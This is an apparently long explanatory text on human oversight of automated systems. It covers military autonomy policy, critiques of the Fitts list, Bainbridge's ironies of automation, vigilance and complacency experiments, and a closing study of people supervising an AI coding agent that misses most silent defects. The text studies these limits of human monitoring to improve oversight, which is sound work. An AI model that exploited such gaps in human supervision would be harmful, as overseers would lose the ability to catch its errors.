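The AI Act does not cover military systems. In the United States the main text is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which dates from 2012 and which the department reissued in January 2023. It classifies weapons by what they can do once someone has activated them:

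- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operators can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

A drone that waits for its operator to press "approve" is semi-autonomous. Its software may find trucks and show them on her screen, as long as she selects which ones to engage. A drone that fires after thirty seconds unless its operator cancels is autonomous, and it counts as operator-supervised if she can stop it in time. An air-to-air missile that finds its target with its own radar after launch can still be semi-autonomous if the pilot chose the target and followed procedures that make it likely the missile will find only that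 aircraft.

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a human in the loop. In a paper for United Nations talks in 2018, the US government said the term was flexible because no single level of judgment suits every situation. It added that human judgment could cover how, when, where and why people use a weapon, and did not have to mean manual control of it.

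On that view, a commander who sends an autonomous weapon into an empty stretch of sea for two hours may have exercised her judgment before it finds any target. This is close to what Baum and Laux call anticipatory supervision. The directive supports such supervision by requiring weapons to finish an engagement within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, or else to stop or get further input from the operator. Much like Article 14, it also calls for controls that a trained operator can readily understand, feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

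Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. The directive exempts some supervised systems, including those that defend a crewed ship against incoming missiles.

In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US promises to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The British discussion card *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?* calls this the only mention of a human in the loop in all of the US Defense Department's strategy and policy. Because the promise covers informing the decision, it would also protect the role of someone like Petrov, whose job was to pass on a warning. Britain promises more broadly that its weapons will always be under human control.

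### What a legal duty can achieve

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) is the best-known criticism of such rules. Green surveyed 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, as Article 22 does. Others require that officials be free to depart from the algorithm's advice, or that human involvement be "meaningful". Green compared the oversight these policies call for with research on how people use algorithms.

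He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because a human is supposed to catch the mistakes. The survey can show only the assumptions behind the policies. His claim that people fall short depends on the experiments, which may not reflect conditions in every office.

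Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before they adopt it. The public would then get a say. Our welfare office would have to test whether its clerks catch wrong claims before it used the software on real ones. That is a better rule than requiring a clerk without such a test, although a small council may struggle to pay for it.

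Supporters of a legal duty can accept much of this. *Human oversight of AI systems*, published on the legal commentary site In Principle, acknowledges doubts about whether people can properly oversee a machine more intellectually capable than they are. But it says European lawmakers knew of these doubts and still chose to give humans primacy, out of respect for human autonomy.

Even if the clerk catches only a fifth of the software's mistakes, a claimant she failed to help is still better off if the law has made the office keep a log, give someone the authority to reverse the decision, and answer to a regulator. Without those duties, the office could say that the computer refused the claim and that nobody there can change it.

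This is a good reason to require authority, records and a responsible organisation, but not to count the clerk as an effective safeguard or let the office use worse software because she is there. Who answers for the mistakes also matters. Article 26 places its duties on the deployer, which sets the workload, but an office could still discipline a clerk for missing an error she had seven seconds to find.

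## The argument that people and machines are not interchangeable parts

A welfare office that must put a competent clerk in charge of its benefits software will probably choose someone who used to decide claims herself, because she knows what a good decision looks like. She learned this by deciding claims, which the software now does for her. In five years she may be badly out of practice, and her successor may never have decided a claim.

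Many researchers in human factors think designers routinely overlook changes of this kind. They call this mistake the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over a human task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. Their case against it is mostly theoretical, with examples from cockpits, factories and hospitals. It can explain why a plan might fail, but researchers need experiments and records to find out how often such plans fail.

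### The Fitts list

The view they attack goes back to 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control. To help planners divide the work between people and machines, the report offered eleven statements about what each did better. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint them all. In shortened form they are:

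| People seemed better at | Machines of the time seemed better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
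| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgment | |

Function allocation means deciding which tasks in a work system go to people and which to machines. Taken literally, the list offers a simple method. The designer splits a job into tasks and assigns each one to whichever does it better, a person or a machine. In the welfare office, the software would add up a household's income, and the clerk would judge whether a claimant has a believable reason for a missing payslip.

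Some of the entries are now out of date. A phone stores more than any clerk can remember, and *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) cites programs that come close to people at recognising images and can beat them at some medical diagnoses. Fitts and his co-authors warned that they could not foresee what machines would one day do. But the critics would object just as much to an updated list, because they reject comparing people with machines one task at a time.

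### Why moving one task changes the others

The critics differ in emphasis, but their reasoning comes down to five steps:

1. Function allocation treats a job as a set of separate tasks. A designer who moves one of them to a machine assumes that the others stay as they were.
2. Moving a task creates new tasks. Someone has to set up the machine, watch it, coordinate with it and recover when it fails.
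3. Moving a task also creates new dependencies. The person now needs the machine to tell her things she used to learn by doing the task, and the machine needs correct input from her.
4. These changes affect how well she performs. She gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, so a measurement of her ability from before the change may no longer hold.
5. A comparison of abilities, task by task, therefore cannot predict how well the person and the machine will do together.

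Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings named the substitution myth in their 1997 handbook chapter *Automation Surprises*. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) reproduces a table from that chapter comparing the promised benefits of automation with what critics say really happens. For example, automation is supposed to free people's attention, but it gives them more things to keep track of. It is also supposed to require less knowledge, but people have to learn how the machine works. The table has no figures, so it doesn't show how often each promise fails.

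Another entry is what Woods and Erik Hollnagel call the law of stretched systems: people use any improvement to do more work or do it faster. In our welfare office, if software saves the clerk nine-tenths of her time on each claim, her manager may well send her ten times as many claims. "Law" is too strong, though, since the office could instead shorten her workday.

In *The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024), Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker describe a study of heart operations in which new monitoring equipment gave staff extra tasks. The equipment did not show blood pressure in a form that the anaesthetic team could use. Before each operation, technicians plugged in the cables, labelled the channels, set the sensors to zero and assigned them to one particular window on the screen. Staff came to call this the "normal" screen, although someone had to rebuild it every time. A designer who had only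 compared how well the monitor and an anaesthetist measure blood pressure would have missed all of this work.

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) argue that no improved version of the list of what people and machines each do better will help, because automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Instead of asking who does what, they would ask how to make people and machines work well together.

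### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made much of this argument in five pages and is still the best short statement of the problem. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants, where operators watch automatic controls and take over if something goes wrong. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of what one would expect.

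She starts with a designer who thinks the operator is unreliable and tries to automate as much of the job as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These may be an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to how anyone would manage them. In that case, automation has removed the easy parts of the job and made the difficult parts harder.

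One reason is that physical skills fade without practice. Experienced operators can move a plant from one output level to another smoothly, with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators overshoot and swing back and forth around the new level. An expert who has only watched the controls for years may overshoot like a beginner. She will then find it hard to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from her own clumsy corrections. She also needs more skill than usual, because something is probably wrong when she takes over.

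The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge notes that people who controlled plants by hand might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over in an emergency can't prepare this way, and has to act on very little information until she can check and think.

Monitoring has a problem of its own. The company installed the computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, and then asks a person to check those decisions. If it uses more information than she can follow, and at greater speed, she can only judge whether the results look acceptable. (Bainbridge also thought that people could not keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens, which is a matter for experiments on monitoring.)

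Bainbridge's last irony concerns training. An automated system that rarely fails gives its operators little practice at handling failures, so the most successful systems may need the largest investment in training. She suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would lack those skills.

She also knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. This is only an anecdote, but it fits her point that operators value their skill and that a job of only monitoring is boring yet carries a lot of responsibility.

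Bainbridge recommended that plants shut down automatically when something goes wrong, if shutting down is cheap and simple. Otherwise, she suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She did not conclude that industry should stop automating. Her paper does not measure how quickly skills fade, so it gives no estimate of how many months of watching turn an expert back into a beginner. A company would need that estimate before deciding how much practice to pay for.

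### A flight deck before and after

An invented example shows how the steps fit together. A pilot who has been holding her aircraft's altitude and heading by hand gets an autopilot that can do both.

| | By hand | With the autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping to the altitude | She moves the controls | She enters the altitude, selects a mode and checks that the aircraft obeys |
| Knowing what the aircraft is doing | She feels it through the controls | She reads it from a display |
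| Keeping her co-pilot informed | He sees her move the controls | He has to notice which setting she changed, or she has to tell him |
| One engine slowly losing power | She feels the aircraft pull to one side | The autopilot corrects the pull, so she may notice nothing |
| Practice | Every flight | Only when the autopilot is off |

The engine is the most worrying case. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it until the correction is no longer enough. The pilot then has to take over an aircraft that is already hard to control, without yet knowing why.

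Suppose that on 100,000 flights by hand, pilots drift dangerously from their altitude 100 times and the crew catches 90 of these errors, leaving 10 uncaught. On the same number of flights, the autopilot makes only 20 such errors, a fifth as many, so by the logic of the Fitts list it should have the job. If crews still catch 90% of the errors, only 2 go uncaught. But if crews catch only 40% when their job is to watch the autopilot, 12 go uncaught, and the flights are slightly more dangerous than when pilots flew by hand.

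The autopilot makes these flights safer only if crews catch more than half of its errors. Comparing how well pilots and autopilots hold an altitude cannot show what share of those errors crews catch, because catching them was not part of anyone's job until the airline installed the autopilot.

The same arithmetic limits the critics' argument. If the autopilot makes only five errors, the flights are safer even if the crew catches none of them. A machine can be so reliable that it hardly matters how well anyone supervises it, at least for the errors we have counted. Their argument matters most for machines that are good enough to use but fail often enough to need a capable person.

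Experiments that Bainbridge cites suggest that the effect of an autopilot depends on what else the pilot has to do. In one, people controlled a single variable better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. In another, pilots with an autopilot reported planning less when conditions outside were abnormal and more when the aircraft itself had an emergency. The researchers thought the autopilot freed pilots to think during an emergency.

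### Judging the pair instead of the parts

If separate comparisons cannot predict the result, the obvious alternative is to study the person and the machine together, as Hollnagel and Woods proposed in 1983. They called the combination a joint cognitive system, a single unit of analysis that designers should judge by how well the whole works.

In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods applied the idea to the AI of the time. He imagined a computer "consultant" that asks its user for data and then offers a diagnosis, which the user can accept or reject. The designers have worked hard to make the diagnosis usually correct. Without really intending to, they have also made the user the interface between the machine and the world, responsible for collecting the machine's data and filtering out its bad answers.

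Woods pointed out that researchers knew very little about how well people filter someone else's answers. He also noted that when a doctor refers a patient to a specialist, the specialist usually takes on both the authority to decide and the responsibility for the outcome. A computer user like our benefits clerk keeps the responsibility but may have little practical authority, because overruling the machine and being wrong could have serious consequences for her. She may end up accepting all of the machine's answers, or finding excuses to reject them all.

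He quotes an account of chip-design software that placed most of a circuit by itself but left five wires unconnected. The engineer who had to finish the job didn't know why the program had put anything where it did, so he had to rethink the whole circuit. The software had done nearly all of the work by the usual measure, but it may have saved the engineer very little work.

Woods wanted designers to find out what people are bad at before building anything. If doctors tend to settle on one diagnosis too early, for example, software that announces its own diagnosis could make this worse, whereas software that shows them the evidence for several possible diagnoses might help. His test of success was whether the person and the machine did better together than either could alone. Researchers now call this complementarity and have measured it in many experiments. The computer consultant in the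 paper was hypothetical, so the paper shows only how such a system could go wrong, but the test is a good one because a hospital can run it.

### The trouble with levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale is open to similar criticism. Bradshaw and colleagues include it among their seven myths, and a task force of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board took a similar view in 2012. It recommended that the Defense Department stop debating how to define levels of autonomy, because it had found the definitions irrelevant to the real problems of using autonomous systems.

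One objection is that a mission consists of many functions, often running at once, and people and machines can divide the work differently in each, as with lane changes and emergency braking in the autonomous car. Another is that the levels cannot always be ranked. Bradshaw and colleagues separate a machine's self-sufficiency, how well it can manage without help, from its self-directedness, how far people let it act without control.

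A machine's freedom to act may be narrower or wider than its abilities. NASA did not let its early Mars rovers use all their abilities, because a failure would have been so expensive, and had a large team of engineers direct them in detail. A car has too much freedom if it is allowed to drive itself in snow it cannot handle. A single number for autonomy would hide the difference between a capable machine under close control and an incapable one under loose control.

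The scale also leaves out teamwork. It describes how to divide a task between a person and a machine, but not how the two might help each other with it.

Some of the blame belongs to the scale's users. The task force itself said that people often misread Sheridan's levels as a ladder of increasing difficulty that a whole vehicle climbs. The later version by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens has four separate ratings, which partly answers the complaint about a single number. Dekker and Woods had mocked that version as "abracadabra", and in 2008 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied that the critics had described it wrongly. They also defended situation awareness, mental workload and trust, which the critics had dismissed as unfalsifiable folk concepts. They did not try to defend the Fitts list.

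The scale still helps distinguish an approval from a veto, but it is a poor measure of progress because it does not imply that a system at level 8 is better than one at level 5.

### Can one person replace another?

The critics have much more evidence that a machine cannot simply replace a person than that one person cannot simply replace another. The two claims are easy to confuse, but they need separate evidence.

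People differ in skill, experience and local knowledge. One clerk may know that a particular employer always issues payslips late, so a missing payslip from there is no reason to doubt a claim. Her replacement may have the same qualifications but refuse the claim because she doesn't know this. After years of only watching the machine, Bainbridge's expert can no longer do the job as well as she once did.

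Yet people can replace each other reasonably well if they share a background and have a chance to catch up. Airlines routinely pair pilots who have never met, and hospitals change shifts several times a day. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* cites field studies of medical, emergency and military teams in which people took over each other's roles as needed, even without specific training for them, because they had kept an eye on each other's work while doing their own. At Bainbridge's plants, the fifteen to thirty minutes before a shift gave operators a similar chance to catch up.

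Training and standard procedures are meant to make this easier, but Hollnagel and Dekker are suspicious of both. They revive an old comparison between industry, which fits people to machines, and Procrustes, the robber of Greek legend who made his guests fit his bed by stretching them or cutting off their legs. Industry "shortens" people when it restricts them to prescribed actions and "stretches" them when it trains them for work that no one could do naturally.

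They object that procedures cannot cover every situation, so a system often works only because people depart from them. They give the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of too little stretching. Boeing insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no new training to fly the MAX, and did not tell them about software that could push the nose down.

This argument doesn't rule out training people to a common standard. A passenger would not want each pilot to invent her own landing checklist. Hollnagel and Dekker themselves want to keep variation "within acceptable limits", so they disagree with their opponents about where the limits should be and how to enforce them.

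### What a machine "team player" would need

The critics propose designing for cooperation from the start instead. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, name two basic requirements. Observability means people can see what the machine is doing and what it will do next. Directability means they can easily redirect it when they see a need.

Gary Klein and colleagues expanded this in 2004 into ten challenges for making automation a team player. Several repeat the earlier demands that each partner be predictable, open to redirection, and able to signal its status and intentions. Others concern negotiating goals, drawing attention to the right things at the right time, and limiting the effort spent on coordination.

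Coactive design, developed by Matthew Johnson and colleagues, turns these ideas into a method. For each part of a job, the designer asks what the person and the machine can each do alone, and how each could help the other. The answers determine what the two must be able to observe, predict and direct. This differs from the Fitts list because a task that the machine can do well alone may still need a display or a control so that someone can help when conditions change.

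The autopilot that hides a failing engine would be observable if it reported, for example, that it was correcting a growing pull to the left and had used 80% of the correction available. It would be predictable if it always disconnected at the same limit and gave the same warning beforehand. It would be directable if the pilot could take over the heading while the autopilot kept controlling the altitude. These changes would let her find out about the engine while she still had time to deal with it.

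However, these features take up attention. Every message is one more thing to read, and a pilot with twenty observable systems may not monitor any of them properly. The requirements also lack thresholds. The definition of observability doesn't specify how much of it a display needs, so the designer still has to test the display on pilots.

*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* argues that pairs are the wrong unit, because a wildfire or a military operation involves many teams and many machines, and no one can plan every combination in advance. As machines become able to do more of what people do, the paper predicts that tasks will shift back and forth between them depending on which is better placed at the moment. That may make the whole system more resilient, but it could also leave everyone unsure who should be doing what. Bainbridge had already warned that people must know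 which tasks the computer is handling, or they will have the same trouble as a human team with unclear responsibilities.

### The dispute over the word "teammate"

Some researchers who want machines to cooperate well still object to calling them teammates. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who is among the best known of these researchers, prefers to describe even very capable software as a tool that people control and answer for.

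Supporters of teamwork between people and machines concede part of this argument. Bradshaw and colleagues, who want machines that "work together with people", say that only people can be held responsible for consequences and only people decide what authority a machine gets. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* recommends collaboration between people and machines but says explicitly that it is not attributing human-like team qualities to machines.

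Calling the autopilot a tool or a teammate may matter little for its design, since a good display for the failing engine would be the same either way. The word matters more for what people expect. A human co-pilot who was struggling to keep the aircraft straight would normally say so. A pilot who thinks of the autopilot as a teammate may expect the same warning from it, and she will be wrong if its designers did not provide one. "Tool" is the safer default for that reason, although people may then wrongly expect the autopilot to do only what they asked for.

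### When a machine can simply take over

The substitution myth, as the critics define it, is almost too easy to refute, because hardly any task can move to a machine without changing something else. An engineer could reply that the changes are often small enough to ignore, and the critics' general argument can't rule that out in a particular case.

People and machines are probably interchangeable when tasks are loosely coupled, so that a change in one has little effect on the others. If a bottle-capping machine fails, for example, the uncapped bottles are easy to see, a worker can stop the line at little cost, and nobody needs to be good at capping bottles by hand. Bradshaw and colleagues accept that there is a good case for minimising human involvement in some manufacturing jobs. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* treats an assembly line as simpler than a military operation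 because it has fewer variables and they affect each other less.

Even a real change to the work can be harmless. Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of writing an essay on a computer, which takes different skills from writing with a pencil and fails when the power goes out. They are right that the computer changes the task, but most writers are happy with the change.

Sometimes a machine has to act alone because people can't respond in time. Signals to a distant spacecraft take so long that NASA designed one control system to handle urgent problems without waiting for Earth. For plants that can fail within seconds, Bainbridge thought only a reliable automatic response would be adequate. If no one could make the response reliable enough and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she said, no one should build the plant.

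A designer can partly judge whether a machine should simply take over a task by asking what doing the task teaches a person that she needs for the rest of her job. Capping bottles teaches her almost nothing of that kind. Holding an altitude by hand teaches a pilot how the aircraft is behaving and how to fly it when the autopilot cannot. Deciding benefits claims teaches a clerk most of what she needs to recognise a wrong one, so the task is a poor candidate for simply handing over to software.

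### Why the Fitts list survives

The list is still in use after more than six decades of criticism. A 1997 review found that it and its variants were still the most widely used technique for function allocation. Fitts himself had lost faith in it by 1962, when he called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

De Winter and Dodou defend the list by treating it as a scientific theory, meant to explain which tasks engineers have already automated. They judge it by six criteria, including plausibility, simplicity and how well it applies to new cases, and conclude that it does well. Engineers in aviation, robotics and car-making have mostly given machines the routine work and left people to plan, diagnose and improvise, much as one would expect from the list.

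The critics could accept all of this, because a theory of why engineers automate a task does not cover what happens to the rest of the work afterwards. But de Winter and Dodou also say that if a machine surpasses a person at some function, the function "must be automated". The flight-deck example puts that recommendation in doubt. The autopilot was better than the pilots at holding an altitude, but whether the flights became safer still depended on how many of its errors the crews caught.

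De Winter and Dodou are more persuasive about the weaknesses of the alternatives. Advice to make people and machines work well together is not enough for an engineer to decide whether to automate a given task. Theories about complementarity and joint systems are also hard to test, since they seldom make predictions that could turn out wrong. The more detailed allocation models do make predictions, but many have been tested only in laboratories.

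They also show that the rest of the 1951 report was much wiser than its list. The report warned against assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when the machines broke down. It also warned that pilots who relied on an autopilot might lose some of their manual skill, and argued that people should have active roles. It even suggested that machines should generally monitor people, whereas many designers went on to build systems in which people monitor machines.

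The list and the criticism are useful at different stages. An engineer can use a comparison of abilities to pick out tasks worth automating, as long as she then tests the person and the machine together. For the benefits software, she could give the same claims to clerks working alone and to clerks working with the software, and count each group's wrong decisions. She should repeat the test a year later, when the clerks have had less practice deciding claims themselves.

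## Experiments on people who monitor automation

Bainbridge predicted that people who only watch a machine would struggle to take over from it, but she did not measure how many faults they miss or how slowly they recover. Psychologists have since measured both in laboratories and simulators, where they can choose when the machine fails and who works with which machine. If they assign people to machines at random and one group misses many more faults than another, the difference between the machines is probably the cause.

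### Missed faults in a flight simulation

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and participants had to catch those themselves.

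For some people, the routine detected the same share of malfunctions throughout, either a low share or a high one. For others, it alternated between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine caught far fewer of its failures than people with the changing one. The changing routine's average detection rate fell between the low and high constant rates, so its average rate alone doesn't explain why people watched it more closely.

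Participants who only had to monitor caught failures very well, however reliable the automated routine was. This suggests that boredom is not the whole problem, and that a manager who gives a supervisor extra work to keep her alert may cause her to miss more failures.

Parasuraman and colleagues presented the results as the first evidence of how complacency affects performance. But a low detection rate alone doesn't establish complacency, because the participants also had to steer and manage the fuel, and may have divided their attention sensibly.

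### Taking over after a failure

A person who notices a failure still has to do the machine's job. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, using a navigation task and an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning. They varied how much control people kept over the decisions, then made the expert system fail.

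People with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the automation failed. The more the system had been doing, the less aware people were and the worse they recovered, although their reported workload did not differ significantly. Those who still took some part in the decisions lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, meaning that people take in less when they follow a decision than when they make it.

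*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) describes a later experiment whose results fit less neatly with the earlier findings. Thirty people took part in simulations with various levels of automation and several failures. They tended to be more aware at higher levels of automation and also reported a higher workload.

### Four explanations for missed faults

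Researchers have four main explanations for why monitors do badly. They are compatible, but each leads to different predictions.

| Explanation | What goes wrong | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of vigilance | Attention fades during a long watch | People miss more as time passes, even with no other task |
| Passive processing | Watching a decision leaves less in the memory than making it | People who take part in decisions recover faster than equally alert people who only watch |
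| Reallocated attention | People turn to other tasks because the machine seldom needs them | They check more when the other tasks get easier or faults become more costly |
| Inaccurate mental model | People don't know what a fault looks like or when to expect one | They miss it even when they look straight at it |

Vigilance has been studied the longest. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the research to Mackworth's 1948 laboratory experiments, in which people became less likely to detect brief targets the longer they watched. But Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that a falling detection rate may mean that watchers have become worse at telling faults from harmless readings, or that they have become more reluctant to report anything.

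Signal detection theory separates these by counting false alarms as well. If H is the share of faults she reports and F the share of harmless readings she reports, her sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, 16% about −1 and 2% about −2.

Suppose that in the first hour she reports 84% of faults and 16% of harmless readings, so d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2. By the third hour she reports only 50% of faults. If she now reports only 2% of harmless readings, d′ is 0 − (−2) = 2, so she can tell faults from harmless readings as well as before but has become more cautious. It might be enough to tell her that false alarms do no harm. If she still reports 16% of harmless readings, d′ is 0 − (−1) = 1, so she has got worse at telling the two apart and may need a rest. However, Skinner and Giesbrecht note that many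 of the usual tasks produce too few false alarms for this calculation to be reliable.

Some researchers doubt that the decline matters outside the laboratory. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes the psychologist Peter Hancock's argument that experimenters create the problem by artificially forcing people to keep watch. The review notes in response that drivers of automated cars also become worse at detecting critical events over time, even in realistic conditions. That's a good point, but it doesn't rule out that the drivers are thinking about something else.

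In the 1993 single-task experiment, people monitored automation well, which favours the explanation that poor monitoring comes from shifting attention to other tasks. Research on cars points the same way. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) reviewed earlier studies and found that drivers who did other things had worse situation awareness with automation than when driving by hand. Adaptive cruise control still requires drivers to watch the road, while a highly automated car lets them look away. It is less clear how often they do. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings on partial automation, in which drivers looked away from the road markedly more often in some studies but not in all.

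Looking away can be reasonable. Suppose a check takes five seconds and one check in 200 finds a fault. Finding each fault then takes about 17 minutes of attention that could have gone to other work. That is worthwhile if the fault would bring down the aircraft, but not if it would only turn off a reading light. Researchers could test whether people look away for this reason by paying them more for each fault they catch. If people then check more often, they were probably weighing monitoring against their other tasks before.

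To test for an inaccurate mental model, researchers could freeze a faulty display and give people unlimited time to say what is wrong. Someone who can't tell would have missed the fault however alert she was. To test for passive processing, researchers would need to compare people who make decisions with people who watch the same decisions, giving both groups the same information and no other tasks.

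*Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026) separates two of the possible influences. Twelve people supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes while the altitude, speed, heading and flaps constantly fluctuated slightly. When one of these changed sharply, participants had to notice and judge whether the autopilot had followed a simple rule.

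The wait between sharp changes ranged from 8 to 92 seconds. Short waits were much more common, so that someone who had already waited a minute could not infer that a change was due. People responded more slowly after longer waits. They also looked around less after long waits and late in the session, but other measures, such as blinks and eyelid opening, differed between the two situations. This difference suggests that disengaging from a task and losing vigilance are at least partly separate. The sample was small, at twelve people, and the analysis left out the roughly one trial in ten in which participants did not respond, which may include the worst lapses.

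### Does more automation make recovery harder?

Many researchers expect more automation to improve performance while the machine works and to make it worse once the machine fails. They call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises the main evidence for it, a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments led by Linda Onnasch.

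Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of a given function or went further along the sequence from gathering information to carrying out an action. The meta-analysis used Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree. A tau of +1 would mean that a measure rose with every increase in automation, and −1 that it fell with every increase.

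| What the studies measured | Average tau | Studies with the expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 | 12 of 16 found it better |
| Performance after the automation broke down | −0.34 | 5 of 9 found it worse |
| Reported workload | −0.24 | 6 of 12 found it lower |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 5 of 11 found it lower |

The benefit appeared in most studies, but the losses appeared in only about half of the studies that tested for them. Tau also doesn't measure how large a loss was, so a study in which people recovered two seconds late could have the same score as one in which they crashed.

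In studies that compared systems for analysing information with systems for choosing an action, the average tau for recovery was −0.90. Onnasch and her co-authors inferred that people are much more vulnerable to a failure once the machine chooses for them, and advised designers to keep people involved in selecting actions if recovery matters. By that reasoning, a drone that proposes a strike and waits for approval already puts its operator at greater risk, because the software has chosen the action. But only two of these studies seem to have measured recovery after a breakdown, so the figure is much less reliable than it looks.

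### Professional operators in a nuclear simulator

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the trade-off with professional operators doing realistic work in a full-scale nuclear simulator. Crews tested the plant's pressure relief system by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system, and then a valve failed to close.

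Crews with more automation handled the valve no worse than crews with less, and scored higher on the study's measure of situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers" of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues objected that this was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, mainly because the computerised assistant had kept working when the valve failed. The effect concerns what happens when the assistant itself disappears or recommends a wrong step. A working assistant may well help a crew find a broken valve.

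They had other complaints too. The awareness measure asked operators which readings were important, not what the readings were, so an operator could score well without knowing whether the valve was open. Each arrangement of the experiment had only eight crews, perhaps too few to reveal a difference. The study did not measure routine performance, which is half of the supposed trade-off. And the operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation.

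The objection about the valve seems to defeat the claim that the study refutes the lumberjack effect. The effect still may not hold in nuclear plants, and Wickens and colleagues accept that this is an open question. More generally, Jamieson and Skraaning think that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and that researchers therefore cannot deduce how a control-room crew will behave from experiments on small tasks. They would rather build up design principles from studies of complex work, and their *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) lists simulator studies of this sort going back to 1997.

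The nuclear study differed from most of the earlier experiments in its participants, the realism of the work and the type of failure, so it can't show that students trust automation too much and experts don't. Three of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis also used experts, in simulations of drones, air traffic control and flying, and their results did not differ noticeably from the rest. To isolate the effect of expertise, researchers would have to give students and professionals the same task, simple enough for both to learn, and make the same assistant fail.

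Experts are hard to recruit in large numbers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission collects data from both licensed operators and novices because each source has strengths and weaknesses.

### Supervising AI agents

Much of the newest work concerns AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people need to supervise agents while they work, because reviewing the finished output misses errors and no one can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people supervise a coding agent while it works.

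Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python each completed six programming tasks. The agent wrote correct code in two of them. In another two, its code failed an automatic check, which came with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, the code passed the check despite containing a "silent" defect. The instructions had warned participants that the check covered only basic functions. Participants had to submit each finished program themselves, so they were in the loop for that step. But the agent changed the code without waiting for approval, and they had to supervise it.

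Participants found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. After the first three tasks, they saw how their programs had performed. They then fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28% before the feedback, but were still almost as confident when they missed one.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

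A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct program in between. In interviews before the experiment, a regular user of AI said similarly that an invented citation "snapped me out of it". The size of the drop is very uncertain because the eleven later cases came from just six people and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, although the drop remained after a statistical correction for difficulty.

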